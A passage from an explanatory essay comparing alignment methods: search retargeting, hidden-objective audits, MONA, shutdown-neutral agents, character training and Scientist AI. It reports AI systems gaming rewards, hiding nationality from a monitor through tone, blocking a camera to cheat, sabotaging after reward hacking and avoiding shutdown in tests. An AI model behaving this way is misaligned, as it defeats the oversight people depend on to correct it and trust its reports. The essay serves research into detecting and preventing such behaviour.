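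Wentworth replied that a search often calls itself to solve smaller problems, and that researchers should edit only the outermost call. Shah accepted that a trained network could have this structure, and saw no strong reason for the method to fail on it. But he expected search to play a minor role, in people as well as in AI. Wentworth thought people have a search that accepts new goals, because they can take on jobs as varied as housing 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Wentworth conceded that most people rely on habit most of the time, and that a person whose search had one fixed target would be quite unlike a normal human.

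Another commenter pointed out that a redirected search may be much weaker than the original. The chess engine Stockfish searches quickly because it has specialised heuristics for judging who is winning. If its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, those heuristics would no longer help, and finding new ones would probably take a separate learning process. An AI redirected towards human values might similarly lose to AIs whose heuristics suit their goals. A defender of the approach answered that an AI has to be good at generalising to count as generally intelligent, and that pursuing the right goal inefficiently may be enough if people can redirect every relevant system.

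*The pointer resolution problem* adds that a network's concept of what people want may be too fuzzy to serve as a target. The method also can't be applied if the network has no search to redirect. Wentworth suggests that such a system may not be very dangerous. This is hard to rely on after the break-in at Hugging Face, because nobody has shown that the agents involved contain a search with a replaceable goal.

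### Auditing for a hidden objective

Researchers may be able to discover a model's objective without knowing how the model pursues it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective, then asked other researchers to find it. The objective was to exploit flaws in *reward models*, networks that stand in for human raters during training. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about these flaws, such as a tendency to overrate recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit many of the flaws.

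The model also began to exploit flaws it had only read about, which suggests it had learned something more general than a list of tricks. Four teams investigated it without knowing what it had learned. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They analysed the data, probed the model's behaviour, and examined its activations with tools that pick out interpretable features. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and did not find it.

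An audit like this requires the model to have an objective, or at least a tendency, stable enough to recognise in different situations. It doesn't require the model to generate candidate plans or select among them by score. The model could have added chocolate because it had learned the rule "include whatever reward models like", without comparing recipes.

The result may be too encouraging, because the training data included documents describing the objective. It probably wouldn't include such documents for an aim that arose by accident. Some models may also have no single objective. If a model's aims depend on context, as shard theory predicts, auditors could discover one and miss another that appears only in situations they didn't try.

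### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers can also change what training rewards, without knowing anything about the resulting mechanism. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to prevent reward hacks that take several steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with the rewards that follow. MONA credits it only with

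$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the results. The agent can still learn long plans, but training encourages them only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both score 0.9, while the program scores 0.5 on thorough tests and 1 on trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the trivial tests with 1.9 and the thorough ones with 1.4, so it favours trivial tests. MONA credits each set of tests with only its own 0.9, so the model gains nothing by writing trivial ones. In the experiment,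 ordinary training produced trivial tests, and the programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA got lower scores during training but wrote better programs.

In another experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised references to nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical ones, and the monitor rarely flagged this. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

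The third experiment used a grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the agent can score twice by blocking the camera first. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the released data, in which an agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of games and one trained with MONA never did.

MONA requires none of the six conditions, because training can reinforce an approved action whether it came from a search or a heuristic. But the approval must not depend on actual outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model completed the loan task, the model learned to pass nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned.

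Heath tested whether a trained classifier could replace the perfect approval signal in the box game. In the best of several small pilot runs, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original experiment. The pilot runs used at most 3,072 training steps, while the original used about a million. An agent that has barely learned the game is unlikely to have learned how to cheat, so these runs are weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

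MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes a single step, such as writing a program that contains the answers to the expected tests. It also gives up good strategies that people can't recognise in advance. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never learn such a move, because an overseer would not have approved it. For now, Farquhar and colleagues recommend better monitoring instead.

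Even with perfect approval, MONA removes only the incentive that this stage of training would create. A model might already have a long-term aim from its other training, and rewarding it one step at a time would not stop it from searching for many-step plans to achieve that aim.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Elliott Thornley has argued that agents can avoid exploitation without a complete ranking of options. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) try to train agents with a useful gap in their rankings. The agents should care about what happens before they are shut down but not about when they are shut down. The paper defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

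Their agents collect coins on a grid, where they can press a button to make the game last longer. Each agent plays a series of rounds on the same grid and can't tell one round from another. In round i, a coin worth c earns

$$\lambda^{\,N - (i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

where N is the number of earlier rounds of the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most that the agent could collect in a round of that length. The researchers set λ to 0.9.

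Suppose the agent can choose between two round lengths and has played three long rounds and one short one. In round five, the formula multiplies the reward for a long round by 0.9 and the reward for a short one by 1/0.9 (about 1.11). The agent would benefit from alternating, but it doesn't know which round it is in. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as many coins as it can.

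The researchers measured neutrality by entropy, which is 1 when an agent chooses each of two lengths half the time. Their neutral agents scored 0.995 on the main test grid. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.199, roughly the score for choosing one length 97% of the time. The researchers measured usefulness as the share of available coins that an agent collects given the length it chose. The neutral agents scored 0.900 and the ordinary ones 0.936.

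These agents were tables of action probabilities, so the method doesn't depend on search. It aims to make one of the six conditions false by producing an agent with no single evaluation that ranks futures of different lengths. But such an agent might still resist shutdown in the real world, where actions usually change only the *chance* of an early shutdown. Thornley and colleagues argue that a neutral agent won't give anything up to change that chance, just as a person who decides to settle a question with a coin toss wouldn't then pay to bias the coin.

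Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested this argument in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* by applying the method to neural networks, including two open language models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then gave the language models new prompts in which a model could give something up to influence when it was shut down. They report that the average probability of doing so fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of prompts on which this was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less. That is a large improvement, but under the coin argument, a neutral agent would give up nothing to influence when it was shut down.

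Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this kind of neutrality makes an agent give up too much value. Suppose a short round offers 1 coin and a long round offers 99. An ordinary agent always plays the long round and collects 99. A perfectly neutral agent averages 50, but it still gets the maximum usefulness score because the measure compares it only with agents that chose the same length. Thornley and colleagues call the cost of their method small, but they mean the number of training rounds an agent needs, while Thorstad means the value the agent gives up. His objection seems right for any task where more time would help a lot.

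Neutrality also doesn't stop an agent with harmful aims from doing a lot of damage before shutdown. The agent would let people turn it off, but the method works only if they notice in time.

### Training a character

Most developers of language models try to give them stable traits, such as honesty, or teach them to follow written principles. Both methods require the traits or principles to keep guiding the model in situations unlike those in training. Neither method requires the model to search or prevents it from searching, but if it does plan, the traits or principles must also influence which plans it proposes or accepts.

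Thorstad argues that language models learn general concepts such as theft, which gives a reason to expect traits learned in training to carry over to new situations. Similarly, a person who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one before. Thorstad uses this point against a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, who assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. Under that assumption, good behaviour in training would not help predict behaviour in a new situation.

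Some experiments support Thorstad's view of generalisation, but not all of them are reassuring. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Sharan Maiya and colleagues trained several open models to adopt particular personas, which withstood attempts to break them better than personas created by a prompt. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that a bad trait can spread too. After they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, it began to give malicious advice in unrelated conversations. This did not happen when the training prompts asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

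Training a model to behave well on one kind of task doesn't always make it behave well on others. Anthropic's study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it continued to misbehave when it acted as an agent.

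Tests show that the usual training to follow instructions carries over unevenly to shutdown. Thorstad describes a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked on mathematics problems and learned partway through that their next request for a problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When explicitly told to allow it, o3 avoided shutdown in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in 0%, but Grok 4 still did so in 72%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance.

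Much of the resistance may therefore have come from confusion about which instruction took priority. But Grok 4's high rate of resistance shows that a clear request works less well on some models than others. None of these tests involved a model that stood to gain much by resisting, so they tell us little about whether a trait would survive a determined search for ways around it. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that a character can lead a model to pursue reward hacks that its training did not directly encourage.

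### Building a predictor instead of an agent

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues accept that very capable agents would be dangerous, and conclude that people should avoid building them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would propose theories T to explain the data D, and another would use them to answer questions. In simplified form, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

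$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(y \mid x, T)$$

Suppose one theory has a probability of 70% and implies a 1% chance that a new drug is harmful, while a rival theory has a probability of 30% and implies a 50% chance. Weighting each estimate by its theory's probability gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 15.7%. A system that relied only on the more probable theory would answer 1%. Bengio and colleagues propose using combined estimates to help human scientists and to block actions by other AI systems when the probability of harm is too high.

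A Scientist AI needs to predict outcomes, and it may search through many theories. But it should score a theory by how well it explains the data, and never by what will happen if people believe it. The proposal therefore assumes that developers can train a powerful predictor that doesn't choose its answers for their effects. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and doesn't test a complete system, so whether developers can do this is still an open question.

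Even if the predictor has no goals, people could turn it into an agent with a short program, as they can with a language model. Using the predictor to block dangerous actions also brings back the problem with graders, because an agent could look for harmful actions that the predictor wrongly classifies as safe.

### Methods, assumptions and evidence

| Method | What it assumes | Evidence so far |
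|---|---|---|
| Redirecting the search | All six conditions hold, the search governs the whole system, and researchers can replace its goal | Edits can redirect small networks, but no one has replaced the goal of a general search |
| Auditing for objectives | The model has a recognisable objective or tendency; it need not search | Three of four teams found a planted objective; the team without access to weights or training data failed |
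| MONA | Approval does not depend on outcomes, and the model has no long-term aim from elsewhere; search is not needed | It prevented multi-step cheating in three artificial tasks, but cheating returned when approval depended on outcomes |
| Training for incomplete preferences | Choosing lengths at random in training leads an agent not to pay to avoid shutdown; search is not needed | Near-perfect neutrality on a small grid; two language models paid to influence shutdown about half as often |
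| Character training | Traits stay active in new situations, including when the model plans | Traits can spread widely, but good behaviour in conversation did not always extend to work as an agent |
| Scientist AI | A powerful predictor can avoid choosing answers for their effects, and people will not turn it into an agent | A proposal without a test of the complete system |
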